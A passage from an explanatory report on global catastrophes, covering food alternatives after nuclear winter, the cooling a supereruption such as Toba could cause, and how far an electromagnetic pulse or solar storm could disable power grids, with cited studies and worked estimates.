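Because a 10% gain wouldn't make up for an 80% loss, some researchers study foods that need little or no sunlight. Seaweed is one of the more promising because it grows quickly in dim, cool water, and a colder ocean would bring more nutrients to the surface. In 2024 Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated that, even with 150 Tg of soot, farms on tropical coasts could expand within 9 to 14 months to produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand. Seaweed contains too much iodine for people to eat that much, so the team assumed it would supply about 15% of the human diet and the rest would go to animal feed and fuel.

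In the budget above, 15% of a normal diet is about 350 calories. Adding that to the 650 calories in the bottom row would raise the share of people with enough food from 34% to just over half. That would save more than a billion lives if people managed to make the rope, build the farms and ship the harvest.

Other ideas need more industry, such as turning wood into sugar in paper mills or using bacteria to make protein from natural gas or hydrogen. These processes don't depend on the weather, but they need electricity, chemicals and skilled staff, which the war may have destroyed or cut off. Xia and colleagues doubt that people could make all the necessary changes in time to help in the second year. A few factories already working before the war would probably be more useful than many designs.

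In *Nuclear winter* (2026), a series of articles and interviews from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jehn argues that it isn't morally misplaced for countries without nuclear weapons to prepare for other countries' wars, though some people object that they shouldn't have to. These countries have no say over whether a war happens, and their people would go hungry anyway.

### What the National Academies declined to estimate

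Congress ordered the National Academies' 2025 study as an independent review of these effects. The panel divided the problem into six stages, from the use of weapons to the effects on society, and said that each stage adds to the uncertainty. It judged the climate modelling to be relatively solid. The weakest stages were the fires and their smoke, and the response of farms, economies and people.

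The panel did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the temperature, harvest or death toll for any of its four war scenarios. It said that poor data and untested models prevent precise estimates for any given war. Its assignment excluded fallout. It reviewed the government's computer models of fire emissions in a classified phase, so outsiders can't fully check that review.

Ross calls the report comprehensive but circumspect, and notes that it largely avoided saying which studies were more credible. Robock and colleagues conclude more boldly from it that a nuclear war could have severe environmental effects, and that the remaining question is how to model them better. Their conclusion is fair for soot that has reached the stratosphere, but the panel left open how much would get there, which is what Los Alamos disputes.

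The panel's refusal to give numbers is understandable, but it leaves governments with little to plan on. The panel could have given a wide range, such as how much soot 2,000 warheads would produce if fuel on the ground were sparse and if it were dense. Without one, readers may take "we can't quantify this" to mean that the risk is small, when the evidence is equally consistent with billions of deaths.

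Toon was more willing to give rough numbers in the abstract for a lecture scheduled at Stanford on 13 October 2026. He wrote that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental change and the breakdown of society together could kill up to ten times as many as the explosions, approaching the population of the planet. He also compared nuclear war to the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, which darkened the sky in a physically similar but more extreme way and wiped out about 75% of known species. His upper figure includes deaths from social collapse, so it isn't a prediction from soot alone, and we can infer little from the asteroid about how humans, who have grain stores and fishing boats, would fare.

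### Measurements that would narrow the range

The fuel in cities is a good place to start, because raising it from 10 to 160 kilograms per square metre in the Livermore model changed the result from almost no effect to global cooling of 1°C or more. Toon notes that satellites can now measure the types and volumes of buildings worldwide. Researchers could combine those measurements with surveys of what typical buildings contain to calculate the fuel at likely targets, rather than debating the case of Atlanta.

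Fire researchers should next burn condemned flats, offices and piles of rubble, and measure how much of the fuel burns, how fast, and how much soot it produces. These tests would replace guesses about how much of the fuel becomes soot and show whether rubble smoulders or burns fiercely, though they couldn't reproduce a firestorm several kilometres across. Aircraft could also sample the smoke rising from large wildfires to find out how much of the soot is removed by rain on the way up.

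The Los Alamos, Livermore and university teams should then all model the same fires, with the same fuel, wind and humidity, and publish their code. The Academies recommend such comparisons for every stage, from fires to crops. If the results still differed, researchers would know that the difference came from the models' physics, not from the choice of suburb. The course of a war would remain uncertain, but military planners could supply more realistic mixes of targets without revealing their plans.

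Experiments on crops are also needed. Growers could raise the main varieties of wheat, rice, maize and potatoes in cold, dim chambers with extra ultraviolet light to find out which still produce a harvest. These experiments would cost very little compared with a weapons programme, but Robock and colleagues say no key US federal agency is funding research on the effects of nuclear war. They report that some nuclear strategists oppose too much attention to the humanitarian effects, because an enemy might conclude that the United States would not use its weapons for fear of damaging the climate.

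## What a supereruption would do beyond its own region

A supereruption would ruin its own region with hot flows and thick ash, and its sulphur could cool the rest of the world, much as soot from cities burning in a nuclear war would. Whether civilisation survived would depend mostly on how severe that cooling was and how long it lasted.

### Flows and ash

The largest eruption our species has lived through was at Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (Park, Lane and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the eruption threw out 2,800 to 5,300 cubic kilometres of rock in about two weeks. Flows of hot gas, ash and rock killed everything in their path, and the crater now holds a lake about 100 kilometres long.

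Ash travels much further but thins out on the way. Toba's ash layer is 0.3 millimetres thick in Lake Chala, almost 7,000 kilometres away on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. A layer that thin does little harm, but a few centimetres can smother a crop, and 10 to 30 centimetres of wet ash can bring down a roof. Ash also shorts out power lines, clogs water intakes and ruins jet engines. When scientists at the US Geological Survey simulated a very large Yellowstone eruption in 2014, cities a few hundred kilometres away got up to a metre or more of ash, the Midwest got centimetres and the coasts got millimetres. The United States could lose much of a year's maize and soybeans, which would hurt the importing countries discussed earlier.

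A somewhat smaller eruption near Naples about 40,000 years ago shows something of this pattern. According to *The Campanian Ignimbrite Eruption*, sites close to the volcano in southern Italy have a marked gap in human occupation, but several Balkan sites under the ash have no break. At two other Balkan sites, in Montenegro and Bulgaria, toolmaking changed around the time of the ashfall, so the damage may have varied a lot even within a small area.

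### From sulphur to cooling

The cooling starts with sulphur dioxide. Pinatubo put about 18 Tg of it into the stratosphere in 1991. Estimates for Toba run from 70 to 6,600 Tg, partly because the amount of sulphur an eruption releases depends on the chemistry of the magma as well as its volume.

Over the following weeks, the gas reacts to form sulphuric acid, which condenses with water into droplets called sulphate aerosol. Winds spread the droplets around the globe. They reflect sunlight, which cools the surface, but they also absorb some of the heat rising from the Earth, which warms it. Small droplets reflect much more energy than they trap, but at a radius of about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), the two effects cancel out.

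Ten times the sulphur would give less than ten times the reflecting area, because droplets in a dense cloud collide and merge, and new acid condenses on the ones already there. If the number of droplets stays the same and each grows to ten times its volume, the radius rises by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, and the area facing the sun by a factor of only 4.6. Larger droplets also scatter sunlight less effectively for their size, while the heat they trap keeps increasing with the total mass. Once the layer is thick, extra droplets have less sunlight left to reflect.

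A droplet with twice the radius also falls two to four times as fast, so particles from a bigger eruption may come down sooner than Pinatubo's did.

This is one reason sulphate leaves the stratosphere sooner than soot. The other is that sulphate absorbs very little sunlight, so it mostly stays near the height it reached in the eruption instead of rising further as soot does.

### Tambora and the year without a summer

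Tambora, another Indonesian volcano, released about 60 Tg of sulphur dioxide in April 1815, 3.3 times as much as Pinatubo. Pinatubo cooled the world by about 0.3°C, so if cooling were proportional to sulphur, Tambora would have cooled it by about 1°C. Most estimates of the actual cooling are between 0.4 and 0.7°C.

Even Tambora killed some 70,000 to 90,000 people on Sumbawa and nearby islands, most of them through hunger and disease rather than the eruption itself. In June 1816 snow fell in New England. Harvests failed across much of western Europe that year, and the price of grain more than doubled in some places. Famine struck Switzerland and Yunnan, in south-west China. Tambora wasn't the only cause, since an unidentified volcano had already cooled the world in 1808–09 and Europe had just finished two decades of war. But no major state collapsed, even though governments had no railways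 to move grain and didn't know why the weather had turned.

### Modelling a supereruption

The cooling after a supereruption is much less certain. For tropical eruptions with about as much sulphur as the higher estimates for Toba, some climate models produced more than 8°C of global cooling and others 2 to 4°C. McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*, traced nearly all of this disagreement to the size of the sulphate droplets. Their own model, from NASA's Goddard Institute, produced almost the same cooling as each earlier study when they used that study's sulphur mass and droplet size, but not when they used its sulphur mass alone.

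They described droplet growth with a simple formula, in which *M* is the mass of sulphur dioxide in teragrams and 0.55 micrometres is the peak average radius after Pinatubo:

radius = 0.55 × (*M* ÷ 18)^*k*

If *k* is 0, droplets never get bigger, and if *k* is 1/3, their number never rises, as in the example above. The true value should lie between the two. The table shows the simulation results for an eruption that released 2,000 Tg.

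| *k* | Peak droplet radius | Effect on global temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 micrometres | about 11°C colder |
| 1/5 | 1.41 micrometres | much colder |
| 1/4 | 1.79 micrometres | moderately colder |
| 1/3 | 2.64 micrometres | about 2°C warmer |

To narrow this down, McGraw and colleagues turned to Samalas, an Indonesian volcano that released about 120 Tg in 1257. Four tree-ring records suggest that northern lands cooled by about 1°C in summer. In the simulations, that fits droplets of 0.86 to 1.22 micrometres, much larger than Pinatubo's. Taking the middle of that range gives:

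*k* = ln(1.04 ÷ 0.55) ÷ ln(120 ÷ 18) ≈ 0.34

When the droplets grow this much, the cooling peaks at just under 1°C, at around 200 Tg, and more sulphur weakens it. Allowing for errors in the droplet sizes, McGraw and colleagues judge that global cooling of more than 1.5°C is unlikely and more than 5°C highly unlikely, however much sulphur a volcano releases.

The 1.5°C limit is less certain than the explanation behind it, because it is extrapolated from 120 Tg to 2,000 Tg using tree rings from one eruption. Trees can respond to a cold summer a year or two late, which blurs the record. The simulations also didn't account for larger droplets falling faster. Droplets have never reached 2 micrometres after an eruption in models that simulate their growth, so the warming in the bottom row may be physically impossible. The team's own droplet model gave a *k* of 1/4, which means more cooling than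 their best estimate, but even then sulphur beyond about 300 Tg makes little difference.

Less rain could hurt harvests as much as cold could. McGraw and Polvani (2025) simulated the effect of eruptions on rainfall and found it modest nearly everywhere. They add that tree rings sensitive to rainfall show nothing unusual across the largest eruption event of the past 6,000 years. But these findings don't rule out a failed monsoon in one very populous country.

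If the worst case is about 1.5°C of cooling, that would be two to four times the cooling Tambora caused. The smallest India–Pakistan war in the previous section would cause roughly as much, but for longer. Cooling of 5°C would be far more dangerous, and could leave a billion or more people without food if countries stopped trading and farmers didn't adapt.

Hazy light may also affect crops directly. McGraw and colleagues note that photosynthesis in a forest increased after Pinatubo, because scattered light reaches shaded leaves. Crops seem to benefit less. In 2018 Jonathan Proctor and colleagues estimated that the change in sunlight after Pinatubo and an earlier Mexican eruption cut maize yields by about 9%, and soy, rice and wheat yields by about 5%.

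### Did Toba nearly wipe us out?

In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that Toba had caused a volcanic winter that reduced humanity to perhaps 10,000 people or fewer. This would explain why people today are genetically more alike than chimpanzees are. It is still the best-known argument that a volcano could wipe out humanity.

The genetic evidence doesn't fit a worldwide disaster well. In 2011 Heng Li and Richard Durbin estimated past population sizes from individual genomes and found a severe bottleneck between 10,000 and 60,000 years ago among the ancestors of Europeans and Chinese, and a milder one among the ancestors of Africans. A small group leaving Africa would explain this better. However, genetic dating is too imprecise to rule out a short crash followed by a quick recovery.

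Archaeologists have also found evidence that people lived through the eruption in northern India, which is much closer to Toba than Africa is (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020, *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*). People also stayed on the South African coast. At a site in Ethiopia, they seem to have eaten more fish as the rivers shrank.

The most detailed climate record comes from Lake Chala, where the mud forms a dark and a pale layer each year. In cool, dry seasons the lake's water mixes more deeply and brings up nutrients. Algae called diatoms then bloom, and their remains thicken the pale layer. Park and colleagues found a thick pale layer just above Toba's ash, followed by a thin dark one, which indicates a cool, dry season and then poor rains. Conditions had largely recovered within about 18 months.

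Two chemical signals of mixing in a lake give an estimate of how much the Toba eruption cooled the area. After the eruption, both changed by about 25% of the range they covered in the surrounding 450 years. Cooling of more than about 2°C would have mixed the lake to the bottom and disturbed its layers, which didn't happen. Toba therefore cooled the area by at most 1°C, and probably by about 0.5°C (25% of 2°C).

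Some evidence does suggest that the Toba eruption may have harmed people as far away as Arabia. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in south-east Arabia's archaeological record between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after it, and suggests Toba as a possible cause. The population there may well have died out. But the gap seems to begin about 6,000 years before the eruption, and a drier climate could also explain it.

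Toba provides strong evidence against a near-extinction but weaker evidence about the climate. McGraw and colleagues warn that a few sites are not enough to establish the global average, and equatorial Africa may have cooled less than Europe or China. Toba may also have released less sulphur than previously thought. Park and colleagues cite ice-core estimates of around 200 Tg of sulphur, equal to 400 Tg of sulphur dioxide, which is a fifth of what many simulations use. If the droplets don't limit cooling as strongly as McGraw and colleagues believe, an eruption with more sulphur could still be much worse. There is also some doubt that Toba was a single event. Seabed ash layers described in *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* suggest that its main phase was about six eruptions over some 10,000 years.

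### How often supereruptions happen

Willis and colleagues use an annual probability of 0.0067%, or about one supereruption every 15,000 years. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar estimate of one every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years.

If eruptions occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in *t* years with a return period of *R* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/*R*). For the 74 years to 2100:

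1 − e^(−74/17,000) ≈ 0.4%

The ends of the interval give 0.15% and 1.4%. The most recent supereruption was at Taupō, New Zealand, about 25,400 years ago, but this doesn't mean another is overdue. With a return period of 17,000 years, there is about a 22% chance of a gap at least that long.

*The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, 2004) gives the older estimate of one supereruption every 45,000 to 714,000 years, based on 42 supereruptions over the past 36 million years. Many more may have happened, because erosion and later deposits remove or hide the evidence. Each eruption missing from the count makes the return period look longer than it is.

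Rougier and colleagues used only the past 100,000 years and fitted a smooth curve to eruptions of many sizes. Geologists have found four eruptions from that period close to or just above supereruption size, and the curve implies that roughly eight more are missing from the record, so the estimate depends heavily on eruptions nobody has identified. It also assumes that smaller eruptions are a good guide to the largest ones. Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010), in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, suspected that eruptions above magnitude 7 work differently. If so, the older, longer estimates of the return period could be more accurate.

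### What 200,000 years of survival can tell us

We can also estimate the danger from how long humanity has survived. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that natural disasters of all kinds have had a constant yearly chance μ of wiping out humanity. The probability of surviving for *t* years is then e^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, our chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. They think μ is probably also below 1 in 87,000, because at that rate the chance would have been 10%.

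This limit may be too low, because people can only calculate it if humanity has survived. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' main model, correcting for this bias raises the limit by less than a factor of two. They argue that if extinction were very likely each year, the few species that learned to study their past would usually have done so early, and so would look back on a shorter history than ours. The correction fails only if becoming capable of science takes a nearly fixed and very long time, which they find implausible.

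For supereruptions alone, the evidence is a little weaker. If the return period is 17,000 years, people have lived through about 12. If each had a 50% chance of killing everyone, our chance of surviving all 12 would have been 0.5^12, or 1 in 4,096. With a 10% chance each time, it would have been 28%. Our survival therefore makes very deadly supereruptions unlikely, but doesn't prove that they're harmless. If the return period is instead hundreds of thousands of years, we may have survived only a few, and we can infer even less about what one would do.

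Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, has a different objection, which is that the people who survived Toba were foragers. If one food ran short they could look for another, and they didn't depend on imports or banks. Most of us now depend on trade and on farming, which is about 10,000 years old. No supereruption has happened in that time, so we have no record of how a farming civilisation copes with one.

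Baum is right about collapse, but his objection weakens the case against extinction less. Far more people are alive now than when Toba erupted, they live in more places, and many still fish or grow their own food. We also have grain stores, greenhouses and weather forecasts. To kill everyone, a supereruption would have to starve all these people within the few years that sulphate stays in the atmosphere, and nothing in the evidence from Toba suggests that it could.

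### Whether civilisation would collapse

A worldwide collapse is possible but unlikely. It would probably take several degrees of cooling, or a milder shock that governments made much worse by closing their borders. The eruption would ruin its own region in any case, and one or two bad harvests elsewhere could kill millions of people. But most countries would still have their cities, ports and power stations when the sky cleared. A nuclear war big enough to cause the same cooling would have destroyed many of these.

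An eruption's location could matter as much as its size. In 2021 Lara Mani and colleagues identified seven places, including Taiwan and the Strait of Malacca, where a much smaller eruption could damage trade worldwide. Governments that prepare only for a magnitude 8 eruption would be unprepared for this more likely danger.

The droplets are the most useful thing to measure, because severe cooling would be much more plausible if they stayed small in a dense cloud. Researchers could keep balloons and aircraft ready to sample the next eruption larger than Pinatubo, which may well come this century. Luis Millán, a NASA scientist who wasn't involved in the 2024 study, told NASA's Sally Younger that researchers need to compare models thoroughly and study droplet size further in the laboratory. Layered lake mud containing Toba's ash, from Europe or northern China, would show whether places far from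 the equator cooled much more than Lake Chala did. Polar ice has a sulphate peak of about the right age, but nobody has found Toba's glass in it. Finding some would confirm the date and give a much firmer estimate of how much sulphur Toba released.

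## Whether an electromagnetic pulse could end more than one region's way of life

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a nuclear weapon detonated high above a country would kill mostly by stopping the water pumps, food deliveries and hospitals that need power. Unlike a volcanic winter, it would leave crops unharmed. The death toll would depend on how long the power stayed off and how much of the world lost it.

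### The three parts of the pulse

Engineers call the parts of the pulse E1, E2 and E3, in order of arrival.

| Part | Duration | Strongest field on the ground | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Under a millionth of a second | 50,000 volts per metre | Damages electronics |
| E2 | Up to about a hundredth of a second | 100 volts per metre | Resembles nearby lightning |
| E3 | Seconds to minutes | 0.035 volts per metre | Drives currents through long power lines |

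E1 begins when gamma rays from the weapon knock electrons out of air molecules about 30 kilometres up. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces a powerful radio pulse (Humphreys 2022, *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats*, written for the US Congress). The pulse can damage electronics directly. Cables also act as antennas, carrying surges into whatever is plugged into them. The most worrying targets are the computers that run substations and the relays that disconnect faulty equipment.

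E2 is probably harmless to the grid, which already has protection against lightning, though some engineers worry that E1 could break that protection first.

E3 comes from the fireball, which disturbs the Earth's magnetic field as it expands and rises. The changing field drives current through long conductors. E3 is over a million times weaker than E1, but its voltage adds up along a power line. At 35 volts per kilometre, it could reach 7,000 volts over 200 kilometres. If the line and its transformers have a total resistance of 7 ohms, that voltage will drive a current of 1,000 amps.

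Grid transformers work with alternating current, and a steady current magnetises their iron cores too strongly in one direction. According to Horton, Schenkman and Greenwood, the transformers then overheat, distort the current and draw more reactive power, which the grid needs to keep its voltage up. If generators can't supply enough reactive power, the voltage collapses and a whole region loses power.

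People would barely feel any of this. The strongest E1 pulse delivers about 0.1 joules to each square metre, roughly the energy needed to lift a coin one metre. The atmosphere absorbs the weapon's gamma rays, and the explosion is too high for its blast to reach the ground. The few people in immediate danger would be those whose lives depend on electronics at that moment, such as patients on ventilators.

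### How far one weapon could reach

E1 travels in straight lines, so it reaches every place from which the explosion is above the horizon. If the Earth's radius is *R* and the weapon explodes at height *h*, the distance along the ground to the edge of this area is:

*R* × arccos(*R* ÷ (*R* + *h*))

For a burst at 400 kilometres, this gives a radius of 6,371 × arccos(6,371 ÷ 6,771), or about 2,200 kilometres. The circle covers *h* ÷ 2(*R* + *h*) of the Earth's surface, or about 3%. For a burst over Kansas, it would take in nearly all of the contiguous United States.

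| Height of burst | Radius | Share of the Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 800 km | 0.4% |
| 88 km | 1,050 km | 0.7% |
| 200 km | 1,580 km | 1.5% |
| 400 km | 2,200 km | 3.0% |

An attacker can't maximise both the reach of the pulse and the strength of its field. According to US defence figures that Humphreys reproduces, a one-megaton weapon produces its strongest E1 field, 57,000 volts per metre, at a height of 88 kilometres. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) reports a Los Alamos laboratory estimate of about 25,000 volts per metre at 200 kilometres. Field strength increases much more slowly than yield. A 10-kiloton weapon can produce 18,000 volts per metre, about a third as much as a weapon with 100 times its yield.

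The field also varies within the circle. In the northern hemisphere it is strongest in a crescent south of the explosion and weakens towards the horizon. The damage may follow a different pattern, because power lines to the east and west tend to pick up the largest surges.

A weapon detonated 400 kilometres up would cover 2.95% of the Earth's surface, so an attacker would need at least 34 to cover the whole planet, and about 40 because the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. Perhaps 15 to 20 would cover most inhabited land. The United States and Russia each have far more than that, but neither would gain anything by blacking out its own cities and those of every neutral country. A state with a handful of weapons could cover only one or two regions. *Electromagnetic Pulse and Geomagnetic Disturbance*, from the US infrastructure security agency CISA, makes a similar distinction: a country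 with basic nuclear weapons and missiles could disrupt a region but is unlikely to wreck the American grid on a continental scale, whereas an advanced nuclear power might do widespread harm.

### The tests of 1962

The best evidence of how an electromagnetic pulse affects real power systems comes from a 1962 nuclear test. On 9 July, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon, Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. In Hawaii, 1,400 kilometres away, the pulse put out streetlights, tripped circuit breakers, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telecommunications relay station, according to Physics Today's *US electricity grid still vulnerable to electromagnetic pulses*. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* reports that 36 strings of streetlights went out. Radiation from the explosion also damaged at least a third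 of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to the American Physical Society.

Three months later the Soviet Union exploded a smaller weapon (about 300 kilotons) 290 kilometres above Kazakhstan. The test started fires and knocked out hundreds of miles of power lines, according to Space Weather Archive's *Starfish Prime* (2022).

The Soviet test is probably the better guide to what would happen in North America. Hawaii was on the weaker, northern side of the American explosion, and its power lines were short. Kazakhstan is a large land mass with a magnetic field similar to that over the United States, according to an article in The Space Review. Electronics have also become more delicate since 1962, when much equipment still used vacuum tubes. But neither test cut power to a whole region for long, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped anyone from repeating them over a modern grid.

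### How much equipment would need replacing

If an EMP broke only relays and control computers, crews with enough spares might restore power in days or weeks. If it burned out hundreds of large transformers, recovery could take years. *The Chips Aren't the Bottleneck. The Transformers Are*, an advocacy article by elchonan, gives the average US wait for a new one as about two and a half years, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

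Congress set up a commission in 2001 to study the threat, and its members expected the worse outcome. Their chairman, the physicist William Graham, compared an EMP with the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. In that blackout, relays disconnected lines and generators before anything could burn, so power was back within two days. An EMP, he argued, might destroy the relays first and leave transformers unprotected when E3 arrived. FERC's *Electromagnetic Pulse*, a summary of studies for the federal energy regulator, also warned that a severe solar storm would probably collapse the grid across large areas, and that replacing transformers would take more than a year.

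The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, found much less danger to transformers. EPRI (2017) concluded that E3 from a single weapon would put only a limited number at risk of heat damage. It then worked with more than 60 utilities to test relays with E1 pulses and to simulate E3 from a weapon over each of 11 places in the United States. E3 could black out several states, but it was too brief to overheat transformers on a wide scale. (A quick blackout might even help, since a transformer stops heating when its alternating current stops.)

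The E1 results were less reassuring. Horton reports that cable surges were larger, and devices failed at lower voltages, than the researchers expected. The pulse did less harm when it struck devices directly than when it reached them through cables, and a fully enclosed metal building protected relays well. EPRI didn't expect E1 to cause an immediate blackout across a whole interconnected grid, but said it couldn't be sure, because nobody knows how thousands of damaged relays would behave together.

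EPRI expected power to return about as quickly as after other large blackouts if utilities had protected their substations against E1. Its researchers found that E1 damage could significantly slow recovery. Few utilities had installed the protection by November 2020, when EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* listed 19 pilot substations, only one of which was finished. The United States has tens of thousands of substations, and no federal rule required them to be protected against E1 when Humphreys wrote in 2022.

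The study covered only the transmission system, a serious omission because it left out power stations, water works and telephone networks. Horton acknowledged in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that an EMP "would hit everything". In OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), which came out of a military-led task force, David Stuckenberg suggested that EPRI had concentrated on equipment whose protection utilities could most easily charge to customers.

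EPRI has the stronger case on transformers because it modelled in detail how long E3 lasts and how fast metal heats. But the commission's concern about slow recovery is harder to dismiss.

### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The best-known estimate of deaths from an EMP is that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year. It goes back to a hearing on 10 July 2008, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's then unpublished novel *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack kills 90% of Americans in a year, and asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." The only basis he gave was that a mostly rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time.

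Others then repeated the number without the reasoning. In 2015 Pry, a former senior member of the commission's staff, told Congress that an EMP could kill "up to 9 of 10 Americans". According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told senators that the commission's 2008 report gave two estimates, two-thirds and 90%. Fox News' *Is America's power grid ready for next attack?* (2025) includes the 90% figure alongside comments from Forstchen, described as an EMP researcher.

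Graham's 30 million is close to the American population in 1860. Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, compared life after an EMP to the 1880s, and the country had 50 million people in 1880. In 1930 it had 123 million, and about nine in ten farms still had no mains electricity. Graham's method predicts that 90% of a population of 300 million would die if we use 1860, 83% if we use 1880 and 59% if we use 1930. Farmers in 1930 had millions of horses and mules, which modern farmers don't, but a modern country would start with far more stored food, fuel and machinery.

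### Food, water and long blackouts

Americans would have enough food in storage to survive for about a year, if they could move it. Feeding 340 million people 2,100 calories a day takes about 75 million tonnes of grain a year. The United States usually has around 90 million tonnes of maize and wheat in storage on 1 September, just before the main maize harvest.

Most of the grain is far from the big cities, which Graham thought had about three days' food. Moving 75 million tonnes a year would take about 8,200 loads of 25 tonnes every day. If each lorry made a round trip of 2,000 kilometres and used 0.4 litres of diesel per kilometre, together they would use 6.6 million litres a day, about 1% of what the country normally burns. The government would have to find generators for the fuel pumps, keep order on the roads and persuade people to eat boiled maize. It could fail at any of these, but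 it is not inevitable that most of the population would die.

Lorries would probably still run after an EMP. The 2008 report by Graham's commission describes tests in which three of 37 cars stalled but could be restarted, and one of 18 lorries needed towing. These results contradict Graham, who agreed with Bartlett that only old cars would work.

Water is more urgent than food, because people can live only a few days without it. When pumps stop, water towers drain and sewage can overflow into rivers, so people who find water may catch cholera or dysentery from it. Hospitals typically have enough generator fuel for a few days. Roughly half a million Americans depend on dialysis, and most would die within weeks if it stopped.

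The nearest real example is Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria cut off power to almost all of the 3.3 million residents in September 2017. The last customers waited nearly 11 months to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the following February, or 0.09% of the population. The mainland sent food, fuel and generators, and many places had power again within weeks or months, so a nationwide blackout without outside help would be far deadlier. It could plausibly kill millions, or tens of millions if it lasted a year. But the claimed 90% death rate is a thousand times the rate in Puerto Rico, and its supporters have never published a calculation that explains the difference.

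Even if the claim were right, an EMP over the United States would kill about 306 million people, or 3.7% of humanity, which is well under the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe before counting any deaths abroad from lost trade. Blackouts alone would pass the threshold only if attackers kept the power off for many months in several of the most populous regions. Many of the roughly 700 million people who have no electricity at home would lose little from a blackout.

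### Solar storms

A solar storm could affect more than one continent at once. When a large cloud of magnetised gas from the sun hits the Earth, it causes currents much like those from E3. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impacts of GMD and EMP Events* (2021) describes the same threats to the grid from both, including transformer damage and voltage collapse. The storm acts on the whole planet, though grids at high latitudes usually face the strongest currents.

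| Storm | Strength | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 1859 | Electric fields in the ground perhaps 55% stronger than in 1989 | Telegraphs failed, and sparks set paper on fire |
| March 1989 | Strongest of the three since modern grids existed | Québec lost power for about nine hours |
| May 2024 | Weaker than 1989 | Grids held, but satellite navigation on some farm machinery failed |

In 1989 a geomagnetic storm brought down the Québec grid in about 90 seconds. The storm also damaged a transformer at a nuclear power station in New Jersey, but most North American grids kept working.

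A storm's ground fields are weaker than E3's but can last for hours or days, which gives transformers more time to overheat. But a storm has no E1, so relays and control computers still work, and forecasters can usually give grid operators hours of warning. A storm like that of 1859 could black out regions of North America and northern Europe on the same day, but it is much less likely than a nuclear pulse to leave crews without the controls they need to restart the power.

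Elchonan notes that the storm American utilities must plan for occurs about once a century, and puts the chance of one in any decade at one in ten. Over the 74 years to 2100, the chance is 1 − 0.99^74, or about 52%. This is the chance of the storm, not of a long blackout. Utilities study the storm so that they can keep the grid running through it.

### Official assessments in 2025 and 2026

Recent official work has focused on cyberattacks and ordinary grid failures. In May 2026 CISA told utilities to prepare to run for "weeks to months" while cut off from outside networks, as Power Magazine's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* (2026) describes. CISA was planning for a cyberattack, but many of the preparations, such as manual controls and tested backups, would also help after an EMP.

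The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 showed how quickly a large grid can fail without an attack. About 60 million people lost power, most of them for around ten hours. In their final report, the European grid operators concluded that a combination of technical faults and successive disconnections of power stations caused the blackout, according to *Nine Days From The Dark* (Walter, 2026). The equipment survived, so Spain and Portugal could restart their grids by the next morning.

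Walter also reports that Mark Lauby, chief engineer of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), considers a cascading national collapse unlikely because the American grid has so much redundancy. NERC nevertheless issued its highest level of alert in May 2026, after large data centres repeatedly disconnected from the grid without warning. Redundancy protects well against scattered failures but much less well against E1, which could damage the main relay and its backup together.

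### Tests on transformers and control systems

A small change in the share of relays that an EMP breaks can greatly change how many substations need repairs. Suppose a substation has 20 relays and an EMP has a 1% chance of breaking each one. The chance that all 20 still work is 0.99^20, or 82%. If the chance of breaking each relay is 5%, that figure falls to 36%, so nearly two-thirds of such substations would need repairs at the same time. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024), part of a modelling project by Sandia, Los Alamos and others, says that the American grid's vulnerability "is not well known", and sets out methods for estimating such failure rates.

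Researchers should test several hundred relays, control computers and power-station controls of different ages, connected to real cables, at 25,000 and 50,000 volts per metre. Some tests should go higher, since Graham told Congress that two Russian generals had described a weapon that produced 200,000 volts per metre. If fewer than 1% failed, even at the higher levels, a nationwide blackout lasting months would be hard to believe unless the transformers burned too.

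To test the transformers, engineers could run units due for scrap at full load and pass E3-like currents through them until they fail. They should include single-phase models, which saturate more easily, and units with worn insulation. They could then feed both sets of results into one grid simulation, because *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids* (2023) explains that a prediction needs to combine E1, E3 and the weaknesses of individual devices.

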